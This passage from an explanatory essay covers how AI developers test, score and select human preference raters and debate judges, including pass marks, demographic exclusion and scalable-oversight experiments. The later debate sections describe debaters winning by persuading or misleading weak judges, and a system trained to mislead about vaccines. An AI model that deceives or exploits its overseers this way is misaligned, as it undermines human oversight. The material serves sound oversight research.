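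Their scores also differ from those in the original theory because they don't depend on whether a loading is positive or negative. A person who consistently opposes the majority can therefore score as highly as one who consistently agrees. Applied to the Senate votes, this scoring would have made loyal members of both parties look competent in one shared culture and hidden the evidence of a split.

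The models' agreement with each other is a more practical concern. On views about science and technology, the models' consensus matched the human consensus on fewer than half the questions (36 percent in the more ethnically diverse countries and 48 percent in the others), yet the models agreed with each other more than the people did. If some raters paste their questions into chatbots, a developer that measures skill by agreement could be badly misled, because those raters would match each other closely, earn high scores and make the honest raters look unskilled.

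Ordinary disagreement can also make attentive raters look unskilled. Suppose the public splits 70 to 30 on every pair of answers, and attentive raters each choose the more popular answer 70 percent of the time. Any two of them match on 58 percent of pairs. The corrected rate is 0.16, so each rater's estimated skill under consensus theory is 0.4, as if they had guessed on most pairs. To judge these raters fairly, the developer has to know how divided people are about each pair.

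*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), a paper on assessing and rewarding preference raters, uses estimates of this kind. Its experiments on two public datasets take the probability that one answer is preferred from existing reward models, then adjust it because such models can be overconfident. A developer with a reliable estimate would expect no more than 70 percent agreement on a pair that splits people 70-30. But Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models were no better than chance at identifying the pairs that divide people. Even with a perfect estimate, a rater who always sides with the 30 percent would still score poorly unless the developer also allows for camps.

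*Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), a study of whether chatbots' answers suit Arab cultures, relies on raters' written reasons instead. Raters from five Arab regions scored 9,738 items, with three raters per item, and each rater's scores correlated at about 0.66 with the average of the others' scores. The researchers counted a rating as an error only when the rater's own explanation didn't support it, which was rare. They didn't use the correlation to rank raters or treat outliers as mistaken, and they kept the remaining disagreement because a single correct label would have settled it "by fiat". This method protects raters who can explain an unusual score, but like the one Weber-Genzel and colleagues used, it misses any error that the rater would defend.

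## Where should the pass mark be set, and whom does it exclude?

A developer that scores raters must also set a pass mark. Schools and licensing bodies have been setting pass marks for much longer than AI developers have, and they have better methods than choosing a round number. Those methods work well for questions with settled answers, such as those about drug doses, but badly for contested questions, such as those about eating meat.

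### How examiners set a pass mark

The best-known method is named after the American psychologist William Angoff, who described it in 1971. A panel of experts imagines a candidate who is only just competent enough to pass. For each question, every expert estimates the chance that this candidate would get it right. If three pharmacists say 90, 80 and 70 percent for the paracetamol question, that question adds the average, 0.8, to the pass mark. If the averages for 20 questions add up to 14.6, a candidate needs 15 correct answers to pass. Panels usually revise their estimates after discussing them and looking at how real candidates did.

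The Angoff method needs questions with right answers, and experts who have roughly the same borderline candidate in mind. A test might have 12 factual items and eight contested ones about whether a chatbot should take sides on moral questions. The expert panel expects a barely competent rater to get nine of the factual items right. It knows that careful people split evenly on the contested items, so it expects the rater to match the developer's answer key on four of them and sets the pass mark at 13.

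But if one camp always agrees with the key on the eight contested items and the other never does, nobody scores four on them, and the panel's borderline candidate is an average of two groups that resembles neither. A rater who agrees with the developer gets all eight and needs only five of the 12 factual items to pass, which someone guessing at random between two options would get about 81 percent of the time. A rater from the other camp fails even with all 12 correct.

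In the contrasting-groups method, examiners give the test to one group they already know is competent and another they know is not. They plot each group's scores as a curve and set the pass mark where the two curves cross. For questions about medicines, a developer could test 50 working pharmacists and 50 people with no training.

This method needs some way of sorting people that doesn't depend on the test. On moral questions, sorting raters by whether supervisors praised or dropped them can build the supervisors' opinions into the pass mark. If the supervisors dropped people for disagreeing with them about eating meat, the two groups' scores will separate neatly, which will make the pass mark look scientific.

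A developer could sort raters by care, using a measure that people on both sides of a contested question accept, such as whether a rater gives the same verdict when the two answers swap places. If careful and careless raters match the answer key equally often on a question about eating meat, that question doesn't measure care and should come out of the test. If careful raters match the key more often, it could still be wrong, because careful people may also be older or better educated and share views for that reason.

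### Which mistake costs more?

Any pass mark on a short test will reject some good raters and admit some poor ones, so the developer has to decide which mistake is worse. Suppose 100 people take a 20-item test with a reliable answer key. In the long run, half of them would answer 80 percent of such items correctly, which is good enough for the job, and the other half would answer only 70 percent correctly, which is not.

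| Correct answers needed | Good raters rejected (of 50) | Poor raters admitted (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 30 |
| 15 | 10 | 21 |
| 16 | 19 | 12 |
| 17 | 29 | 5 |

With a pass mark of 15, a good candidate fails about 20 percent of the time and a poor one passes about 42 percent of the time. If the two mistakes are equally bad, 15 and 16 are almost equally good marks. The best mark rises to 17 if admitting a poor rater is twice as bad as rejecting a good one, and falls to 14 if the reverse is true. The mark also depends on who applies. If nine in ten applicants were good and the two mistakes were equally bad, the best mark would be about 11, which nearly every applicant would reach.

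For raters who check drug doses, admitting a poor rater may be a worse mistake than rejecting a good one. But a developer can catch poor raters later with hidden reference questions, and other raters can outvote them in the meantime. The developer rarely learns that it rejected a good rater, because it never sees the work that person would have done. Developers probably set their pass marks too high for this reason.

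A longer test reduces both mistakes at once:

| Items | Correct answers needed | Good candidate fails | Poor candidate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 20% | 42% |
| 60 | 45 | 13% | 24% |
| 100 | 75 | 9% | 16% |

Even on a 100-item test, about one poor candidate in six passes, because 70 and 80 percent are close together. A developer that can't afford a long test could give everyone who isn't clearly bad a paid trial week and extend the test with hidden questions during that week.

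### Twelve facts and eight opinions

These calculations assume that the key is right. On the earlier test of 12 factual and eight contested items, a pass mark of 75 percent, the same proportion as InstructGPT's cutoff, is 15 items. Carla gets 95 percent of the factual items right, or 11.4 on average, and matches the developer's key on three contested items. Her average total is 14.4, or 72 percent, which is below the pass mark. Dan matches the key on 80 percent of both kinds of item, so his average of 16 is above the pass mark, although he gets fewer factual items right than Carla.

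These are average scores, and luck affects the score in any one sitting. Carla can pass by getting all 12 facts right, which she would do about 54 percent of the time. Dan would pass about 80 percent of the time.

Making the test three times as long hurts Carla, because luck matters less on a longer test and she was relying on it. The test now has 36 factual and 24 contested items, and a candidate must match the key on 45 to pass. If Carla matches it on nine contested items, the same share as before, she must get all 36 factual items right, and her chance of passing falls to 16 percent, while Dan's rises to 87 percent.

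Dan may still be the better hire if the developer wants raters to apply its policy. If the developer wants someone to catch wrong doses, the eight contested items only make the test worse. It could replace them with eight additional factual items, which would also give a more precise score than 12 items can.

Developers need a way to decide which items to score. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, borrow a scale from research on media content. The scale runs from things anyone can observe, such as how often the name Susan appears in a document, to tasks that draw on people's own beliefs and experience, such as recognizing sexist or political language. Tasks in the middle, such as labeling an unclear image, include some real ambiguity even though guidelines can define them well. When raters disagree about how often Susan appears, somebody has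 miscounted, but their disagreement about sexist language may be what the developer is trying to measure, so it is a poor basis for failing anyone.

### Who is left in the pool

A one-sided answer key usually excludes some groups more than others, because views on contested questions vary with religion, region and ethnicity. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49 percent supported privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous peoples) and 48 percent preferred equal treatment across race and religion. The privileges had the support of 73 percent of Malay respondents, while 65 percent of East Malaysians preferred equal treatment. If a developer made equal treatment the right answer to a test item, 65 percent of the East Malaysians would get it right, compared with at most 27 percent of the Malays.

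Even a check on effort can change the demographic mix of a rater pool. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, asked 123 people in the United States to judge the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into a bad reply. The researchers recruited for balance across age and ethnic groups. They later removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. This was a reasonable way to screen people without penalizing dissent, but according to the published counts, it removed 14 of the 61 men (23 percent) and only five of the 62 women (8 percent). A developer that wants a balanced pool should still remove people who didn't read the conversations, then recruit replacements from the groups that lost the most members.

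Trust-and-safety experts at Google had labeled the same conversations, with one expert proposing each label and five others checking it. Their labels differed from the crowd's majority on 34 percent of conversations. The experts alone called 30 percent unsafe, and the majority alone called 4 percent unsafe. If Google had used the experts' labels as an answer key with a 75 percent pass mark, a rater who always agreed with the majority would have scored 66 percent and failed.

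The experts may have been right about many of these conversations. They also write the guidelines for Google's raters, so some of the gap may reflect policy that the crowd didn't know. Either way, the test would have favored people who are quick to see danger, and Google could not then have learned from their answers how cautious most people want a chatbot to be.

Developers who compare raters with the majority instead of an expert key have a milder version of this problem. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, measured how well individual raters agreed with the majority label in several datasets. In one, 1,481 people judged whether short texts were positive or negative, and around a third of them had very low agreement with the majority. White raters had an average kappa of 0.42 and Black raters 0.37, while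 differences by gender and by politics were not statistically significant.

The gap between Black and White raters is small compared with the variation within each group, where the standard deviation was about 0.26. The gap may also be less certain than it looks, because the researchers' significance test implies about 2,390 data points, which is more than the number of raters in the dataset, and they don't explain why.

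A small gap in average agreement between groups can still matter if the pass mark is strict. If agreement in each group followed a bell curve, a cutoff of 0.4 would admit 53 percent of White raters and 46 percent of Black raters, while a cutoff of 0.7 would admit 14 and 11 percent. The difference in percentage points is smaller at the higher cutoff, but Black raters would be only 79 percent as likely as White raters to pass, down from 86 percent at the lower one.

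### Does the mix change the trained system?

Excluding some raters would matter little to users if a system came out the same whoever trained it. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a program that detects toxic comments. The program learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would judge a new comment. The person running it chooses how many jury seats go to each group. The program then draws raters to fill the seats, predicts their verdicts and combines them. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up to measure how often the result changes.

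The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. The juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the original dataset would have supplied. Using them changed the program's decision on 14 percent of comments. That is a large effect for a change in who votes, but it doesn't establish that the new decisions were better.

Jury learning can only give more seats to people whose ratings are already in the data, so it can't restore a view if an entry test has removed everyone who holds it. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), which describes a similar way of predicting individual raters' answers, warns that such models are no substitute for recruiting enough people from minority groups. Predicting a group's opinion also makes it easy to overlook disagreement within the group.

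In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to score responses to questions about gender on qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. The researchers then trained seven language models separately on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants.

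Models trained on different groups' ratings showed small but measurable differences. Those trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and those trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. GPT-4o-mini, an AI model, scored the answers. It agreed with human experts 85 percent of the time, but its standard for emotional awareness may be closer to some groups' than to others'. The results are therefore good evidence that the models differed but weak evidence that any group's ratings were better.

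How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than who gave them. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with an untrained model. Averaging the ratings for each response reduced it by 0.229, taking the majority's rating by 0.158, and using only responses on which all raters agreed by 0.039.

The amount of data probably explains some of this, since raters disagreed on about 85 percent of responses and the full-agreement rule left little to train on. But averaging leaves one score per response, just as majority voting does, and it did nearly as well as keeping every rating. Majority voting therefore seems to have discarded something useful. A developer could set a pass mark that admits a varied group of raters and still lose most of the benefit by keeping only the majority's answer after the test.

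### The four-fifths rule

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which several US federal agencies adopted in 1978, give employers a rough test for whether a hiring exam excludes one group too heavily. The employer divides each group's pass rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If the result for any race, sex or ethnic group is below four fifths, or 0.8, agencies have generally treated it as evidence of adverse impact. If 60 percent of one ethnic group and 30 percent of another pass a general-knowledge test, the ratio is 0.5, and the employer would need to justify the test.

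The rule is crude when groups are small. Aroyo and colleagues kept all 22 of their Latine raters and 23 of their 29 Black raters, so the ratio of the two retention rates was 0.79, just under the 0.8 threshold. Keeping one more Black rater would have raised it to 0.83. A developer should treat a low ratio as a reason to examine the test, and then check whether the difference could easily be due to chance.

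Adverse impact was never illegal by itself. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employment discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) explains that someone bringing a claim must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is, in the statute's words, "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". An employer that shows this can still lose if the other side identifies a less discriminatory alternative.

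The federal government is withdrawing the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded on June 9 that the guidelines are based on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. According to Husch Blackwell, a law firm, former leaders of the agencies replied that the Supreme Court had allowed this part of the law to operate for many years. They also objected that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

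On October 16, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, sent the White House a final rule for review. The rule would rescind the interpretive parts of the EEOC's employee selection guidelines. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) says these parts probably include the advice on identifying adverse impact. The EEOC planned to finish the rule in November and have it take effect in January 2027. The guidelines remain in force for private employers until the published rule takes effect.

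The four-fifths rule is losing its official backing, but the law it helped people apply has not changed. That law is Title VII, and only Congress can repeal it. Duane Morris' *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026) notes that private plaintiffs can still bring claims.

Much rating work may fall outside Title VII, which protects employees and job applicants, because many raters are independent contractors and many live in other countries. The law doesn't cover opinions about eating meat, but it does cover religion, so a developer that uses a test on abortion or assisted dying to hire employees should check whether Catholics or Muslims fail far more often than others.

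### Training, quotas and separate pools

The simplest alternative to excluding people is to teach them. Kraus and Kroll recommend one or more practice rounds, with a researcher on hand to answer questions. A candidate who misunderstood "harmful" can then learn what it means instead of losing the job. Developers should teach candidates before retesting them, because a second attempt without teaching mostly gives people another chance to pass by luck. Someone who is right 70 percent of the time has about a 66 percent chance of passing at least one of two 20-item tests.

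Training can also go too far. Kraus and Kroll recount a UCLA project that sorted television shows by how violent they were. The researchers focused so much on getting raters to agree that their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action series about crime. The raters applied the scheme consistently, but few viewers would have agreed with the result. A developer can safely train raters to notice a wrong dose or read both answers to the end, but if it trains them until they agree about eating meat, it will lose the range of views it may have hired them for.

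A developer can control the mix of raters directly with quotas, by setting a minimum test of reading and basic facts and then filling a fixed number of places from each group among those who pass. In the earlier example of two equally large groups, 60 percent of one and 30 percent of the other passed a general-knowledge test, which tilted the pool towards the first group's moral view. Hiring 300 people from each group restores an even split of moral views, provided that those who passed think like the rest of their group. To fill these places, the developer has to test about 500 people from the first group and 1,000 from the second.

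The developer also has to choose which groups get places, and obvious categories can miss important differences between raters. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) reports that younger raters were more likely to call a conversation unsafe, and that ethnicity mattered only in combination with another factor, such as gender or how harmful the conversation was. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. With a single quota for Asian raters, the result could therefore depend on which ones happened to be recruited.

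Reserving places in the rater pool for a group doesn't guarantee that the group will influence the data. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) points out that crowdsourcing projects often set no limit on how much one person can label, so a few prolific workers may supply most of the answers. If only three people judge each item, members of a small group will usually be absent or outvoted. A developer that uses quotas should cap each rater's share of the work and keep individual answers.

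*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes another way to stop majority voting from erasing a group's views. It infers the rules that different groups seemed to follow when calling something unsafe, and suggests adding minority groups' rules to the majority's. These added rules can only make a system more cautious, so they don't help a minority that thinks the majority is already too cautious.

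American employers take a legal risk if they set quotas by race or sex. In June 2026 the EEOC rescinded its guidelines on voluntary affirmative action, which employers could cite in their defense. National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) notes that two older Supreme Court decisions allowing some voluntary plans still stand, but neither gives an employer a general right to reserve jobs by group. A developer that wants raters with different views on assisted dying could instead ask applicants for their views and balance the pool by their answers. This would measure opinion more directly than race or sex would, but applicants may misreport their views if they learn which ones are in short supply, and some states restrict hiring by political belief.

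A developer could also follow Coyne's suggestion and give each kind of question its own raters. Carla would join the pool that checks facts, and Dan would too if 80 percent is good enough. Both could join a broader pool that judges contested questions, where the entry test covers only whether people read and understand the answers. For answers about assisted dying, the first pool would check the claims about Oregon's law, and raters in the second would see any corrections before choosing the answer they prefer.

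This takes more time and money than a single pool, and the developer has to make sure the broader pool's judgments are used. If the developer always lets the fact checkers' overall preference decide, their views on assisted dying will count twice and the broader pool will have no effect on the system.

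## How good must a judge be for scalable oversight to work?

A poor judge in a debate between AI systems may do more damage than a poor rater comparing ordinary answers. Other raters can partly outvote the poor rater, but debate training rewards the systems for whatever persuades the judge. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe debate as an amplifier. It should improve the judgment of someone who can follow an argument they couldn't have thought of and who drops a bias once a debater points it out, but worsen the judgment of someone who accepts any claim that fits what they already believe, since the debaters will learn to supply such claims.

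If this is right, debate works for judges above some level of ability and fails for those below it. Irving and Askell say this model is "only intuition" and could be wrong. The range of abilities between clear success and clear failure might be very wide, or the necessary level might vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them.

### Finding and training better judges

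Irving and Askell hoped that developers could find or train "superjudges". They had in mind Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, in which some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals and stayed accurate for years. Brief training in probability also improved ordinary forecasters, and the benefit was still visible a year or two later.

Irving and Askell suggest identifying good judges by comparing a person's verdicts with those of other judges, of experts, or of people who had more time to think. The last comparison is attractive because it needs no answer key, although people who think for longer can still share a bias. Irving and Askell don't assume that filtering judges in any of these ways works, and they warn that a filter could bias the choice of judges. They would first try filters on questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judges don't. Those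 trials help only if skill at judging carries over to other questions, and they leave open whether it does. They think skill at weighing arguments might carry over between fields even where knowledge doesn't.

Finding rare talent may not be enough, because scalable oversight might require tens of thousands of people. If one candidate in 50 were a superjudge, a developer would have to test 500,000 people to find 10,000.

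Some failures also come from the debate format. In an informal trial, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, and the layperson judging them believed the one who was lying. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert never noticed. In a second debate, on a different question, the researchers let the judges ask questions throughout, and every judge identified the honest expert. Two debates are weak evidence, but a developer whose judges fail should check the format before replacing them.

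### Which contested questions have an answer to find?

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) funds research on human supervision of AI. Its research agenda *Cognitive Science* assumes that AI outputs have "some in-theory knowable ground truth quality", even if nobody can recognize it immediately.

Many contested questions meet this assumption. People argue about whether cloth masks block viruses as well as surgical masks do, but researchers can find out with laboratory tests. They could also measure whether repeated disclaimers drive suicidal users away from a chatbot.

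The assumption is harder to defend for the question of whether doctors should be allowed to help patients die. Even if this question has a true answer, researchers can't score judges against it without an independent check, which McGrath says ethics lacks. The assumption also fails when an output has one good effect and one bad effect and people disagree about which matters more.

Debate has no threshold for judge ability on questions without a correct answer, because the threshold is the ability needed to find that answer. Irving and Askell expect some moral disagreements to remain even if people had unlimited time and knowledge. They suggest that an AI system should recognize such a disagreement and either act in a way that is reasonable whichever side is right or leave the matter to further human deliberation.

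### Believers and skeptics judge claims about COVID-19

Some questions with known answers still divide the public, which makes them useful for experiments. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) surveyed 650 people in the United States about COVID-19 and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views on matters such as vaccines and masks, and half were skeptical. The researchers took 121 claims from a dataset that experts had checked against scientific papers.

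Each judge said whether a claim was true, spent three rounds reading arguments from AI advisers and questioning them, and then answered again. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, argued opposite sides. In the other sessions, one copy argued for a side the researchers had assigned at random, so it argued for the wrong side about half the time. The table shows how often judges were right before and after.

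| Judges' prior belief | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Mainstream judges ended up 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with a single adviser. The gap for skeptics was 4.7 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.2), although a figure caption in the paper presents it as significant.

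The two groups were almost equally accurate at the start, probably because a person's general outlook is a poor guide to whether a particular claim is true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Someone who distrusts masks may accept that claim more readily than someone who trusts them.

Mainstream judges did worst when they started with the correct answer and a lone adviser argued against it. They kept their answer in 39.5 percent of 76 sessions, while skeptics kept theirs in 60.9 percent of 64. With so few sessions, the size of the gap is uncertain, but the result is still a good reason not to treat orthodox opinions as evidence of good judgment.

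Rahman and colleagues then had GPT-4o act as the judge, with personas that matched the human judges' demographics, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. After a debate, these AI judges were right 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for the human judges. The comparison is slightly unequal because the debaters knew the AI judges' personas but knew nothing about the human judges. When the debaters didn't know the personas, the AI judges were right 77.3 percent of the time. GPT-4o without a persona was right only 69.8 percent of the time, which is puzzling because a persona contains no information about whether a claim is true.

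The personas were also poor substitutes for the people they described. After debates, they reached the same verdict as the matching person 66.1 percent of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4o did without a persona (67.9 percent). Two judges who are right 70.1 and 78.5 percent of the time would agree on about 61 percent of claims even if their mistakes were unrelated. A developer shouldn't use such personas in place of people on a representative panel, even if they judge COVID-19 claims accurately.

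Rahman and colleagues also tested 184 claims about climate change, but only with AI judges, so their comparison of human believers and skeptics covers only one topic. About 80 percent of the climate claims were true, so a judge could have reached about 80 percent accuracy by calling every claim true.

### Unfamiliar topics and groups of judges

Carro and colleagues chose topics on which people have weaker opinions, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. They recruited 507 people for five versions of the experiment, and about half started with a false general belief about their topic. Each judge chose between a true statement and a plausible false one.

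The researchers left out questions without a known answer, which ruled out many of the politically polarized topics on which people hold their strongest beliefs. A debate might change somebody's mind about one of these topics, but the researchers couldn't have told whether that person's judgment had improved. They plan to study these questions separately, with measures such as bias and fairness.

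The rise from 41.3 to 57.6 percent in the main experiment is less impressive given that guessing would achieve 50 percent. Of the 92 people, 38 answered correctly before the debate and 53 after, and 92 random guesses would produce at least 53 correct answers about 9 percent of the time. Debate did move people towards the truth, but it may have done little more than correct a mistaken first impression. A single adviser didn't help (51.3 percent correct before and 48.8 percent after).

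Combining several judges' verdicts worked better. When Carro and colleagues pooled people into small groups and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after it. Confident judgments were also more often correct. Judges were at least 85 percent confident in only about a quarter of judgments, and about 75 percent of those were correct, compared with 61.3 percent of all judgments.

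AISI lists confidence weighting among its open questions, and this is encouraging early evidence for using it on questions of fact. On a moral question, it would just give more weight to whoever feels most certain.

### Has anyone found the threshold?

None of these experiments establishes the threshold that Irving and Askell conjectured. Carro and colleagues came closest to a direct test when they showed the same debates to several AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 started at almost the same level (85.3 percent) and fell to 79.0, though that drop could be chance (p = .068). Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. People started far below all of them and improved. A judge's prior knowledge therefore didn't predict whether debate would help.

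Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate helps most when the debaters are more capable than the judge, but not by too much. The human judges don't fit this idea well, because they probably faced the widest gap in capability and still benefited from debate.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found a more specific condition in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They compared two setups. In one, an AI model solved a programming problem or logic puzzle, a second copy of the model acted as critic and said whether the solution was right, and a weaker model judged the solution. In the other, the first model defended its solution without a critic. They scored judges on identifying both right and wrong solutions, so a judge couldn't do well by approving everything. The last column shows how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the solution for themselves.

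| Judge | Task | Problems it could solve alone | Gain from adding a critic | Checking, without → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 12.5% | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 28.8% | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65.2% | 7.3 or 14.0 points, depending on the prompt | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59.0% | No clear gain | 82% → 31% |
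| Qwen3-4B | Code | 52.0% | No clear gain | 67% → 53% |

Three judges gained because the critic was better than they were at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and because these judges checked its objections. The critic was no better than the other two judges, and both checked less once they had its opinion to repeat. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique achieved most of the benefit at lower cost.

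A single ability threshold for all tasks can't explain this pattern, since Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight and still gained. Among the three judges of code, only the most able gained, which would fit a threshold for code between 59 and 65 percent. But three judges, each with a different debater, are far too few to establish one. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are a small sample, and all their judges were AI models.

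A developer could still test people for the same two conditions. On problems with known answers, it can compare the critic's accuracy with the judge's unaided accuracy and record whether the judge checks the critic's objections or just accepts them.

A developer also has to set the accuracy threshold for each topic rather than for the average, because judges with the same average accuracy can have different effects on training. Suppose two judges are each right in 70 percent of debates. The first makes random errors, so an honest debater has a 70 percent chance of winning on any topic, and training on the verdicts favors honesty throughout. The second is always wrong about vaccines, which make up 30 percent of the debates, and always right about everything else. Training on this judge's verdicts teaches the system to mislead people about vaccines.

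Debaters trained to win might find such weaknesses more easily than the debaters in these experiments, which had no such training. Irving and Askell wanted to know how well judges do against the best possible debaters, and judges could need much more ability for that than they need against GPT-4o.

### Should developers screen judges for their beliefs?

Rahman and colleagues' results give developers little reason to exclude people for their general beliefs. Replacing all the skeptics with mainstream judges would have raised accuracy after debate only from 70.1 to 71.1 percent. Screening people by their view of the disputed claim makes even less sense, because a developer that already knows the answer doesn't need the debate. On a question of values, such screening would decide the result in advance.

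A mix of beliefs can protect a panel from its members' shared mistakes. Carro and colleagues gave AI judges either a true or a false belief about each topic and let panels of seven discuss the debates. In panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5 percent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 percent of the time. In panels that mixed models and demographic personas, they gave up a correct answer 11.1 percent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 percent of the time, so the discussion corrected more errors than it caused. It isn't clear whether the models or the personas made the difference, or whether people would behave the same way.

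A better way to balance a panel than giving every belief equal numbers is to test judges on debates with known answers, including some that each side would dislike, and keep recruiting until those who pass hold a reasonable mix of views. On vaccines, for example, mainstream judges would have to accept a true claim that sounds skeptical, and skeptics a true claim that supports vaccines. If 3 percent of the public thinks that vaccines contain microchips, reserving half the seats for them would make a factual panel worse.

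A developer could also give unreliable raters less influence instead of excluding them. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes adjusting the Bradley-Terry formula to account for how well a rater's choices are likely to match their real preferences. In the paper's test, this produced reward models that put more weight on factual accuracy. The adjustment suits a rater who cares about correct drug doses but can't check them. On moral questions, it could leave dissenters with almost no influence, as Dawid and Skene's method can.

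### When to rely on the person and when on the AI

Bridgers, Jain and colleagues describe two ways to combine human and AI judgment. In "rater assistance", an AI tool helps a person judge, for instance by pointing out flaws in an answer. In "hybridization", people and AI raters work separately, and the developer chooses whose judgment to use for each item.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested both on checking facts in AI outputs. Combining human and AI ratings according to the AI rater's confidence gave better results than either alone. To see why, suppose an AI rater is confident about 60 of 100 claims and gets 57 of those right, but gets only 24 of the other 40 right. People are right 80 percent of the time on both kinds of claim. The AI rater alone gets 81 right and people alone get 80. If people rate only the 40 claims the AI rater is unsure about,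 and the AI rates the rest, the total rises to 89. The method depends on the AI rater's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy, which the developer has to check on claims with known answers.

Jain and colleagues found that an AI assistant improved people's accuracy, but people relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly warns that a persuasive explanation could lead a rater to always defer to the AI, which might remove the benefit of having a human rater. A debate judge who reads two opposing, persuasive explanations at least has a reason to doubt each of them.

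Work on such combinations continues. Sampura Research, a nonprofit founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, has made building better judges its first goal, and it counts hybrids of people and AI as judges.

Confidence is a poor guide to who should decide a question of values. Bridgers and colleagues argue that something counts as a human value only if people actually hold it, so an AI rater can't replace people as the source of those values. A commenter on their post objected that people are inconsistent, and that a sufficiently capable AI could predict what a committee would decide without convening it. Bridgers and colleagues replied that checking the predictions would still require asking people. The COVID-19 personas support this reply, since they often judged the claims correctly but were bad at predicting the people they imitated.

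### Dividing the work between judges and a panel

All this supports Coyne's suggestion to give each kind of question its own raters. The psychiatrists, for example, disagree about whether a chatbot should keep reminding distressed users that it is an AI. Judges who have passed a test on similar questions could read debates about the evidence and estimate how many users the reminders drive away, and how many would mistake the chatbot for a professional without them. A representative panel would then decide whether preventing those mistakes is worth losing those users.

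The judges should give the panel probabilities instead of verdicts, since judges in the COVID-19 debates were still wrong three times in ten. The panel could also vote on a cutoff before it sees the judges' estimate, deciding, for example, that the chatbot should give reminders if they drive away fewer than one user in 50. Panel members then can't adjust the facts to suit the policy they want, and judges who don't know the cutoff can't easily steer the decision. None of the experiments described here tested this arrangement.

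The main objection is that dividing a question can favor one side before anybody votes, because whoever classifies each part decides which group will answer it. In a dispute about whether a chatbot should describe fishing as cruel, one person may call "Do fish suffer?" a scientific question and send it to the tested judges. Another may reply that biologists can describe a fish's nerves and behavior, but that deciding what counts as suffering is partly a moral question and belongs to the panel.

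The choice of factual questions can be just as partisan. If the panel on assisted dying receives estimates of pain, cost and abuse, its members will naturally compare consequences. A member who thinks that doctors must never kill may accept every estimate and consider them irrelevant. Although the briefing contains no false statements, it makes that member's view look like a refusal to consider the evidence.

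People from both sides should therefore decide together which questions are factual and which are moral, and the panel should be free to take back any question it considers moral. The developer can also test whether the division affects the verdict by having each side write its own version and giving the two versions to separate panels, drawn at random from the same population. If the verdicts clearly differ, the framing is affecting the result, and the developer would do better to give a panel the whole question, with both sides' evidence, and accept that some members will vote partly on mistaken beliefs about the facts.
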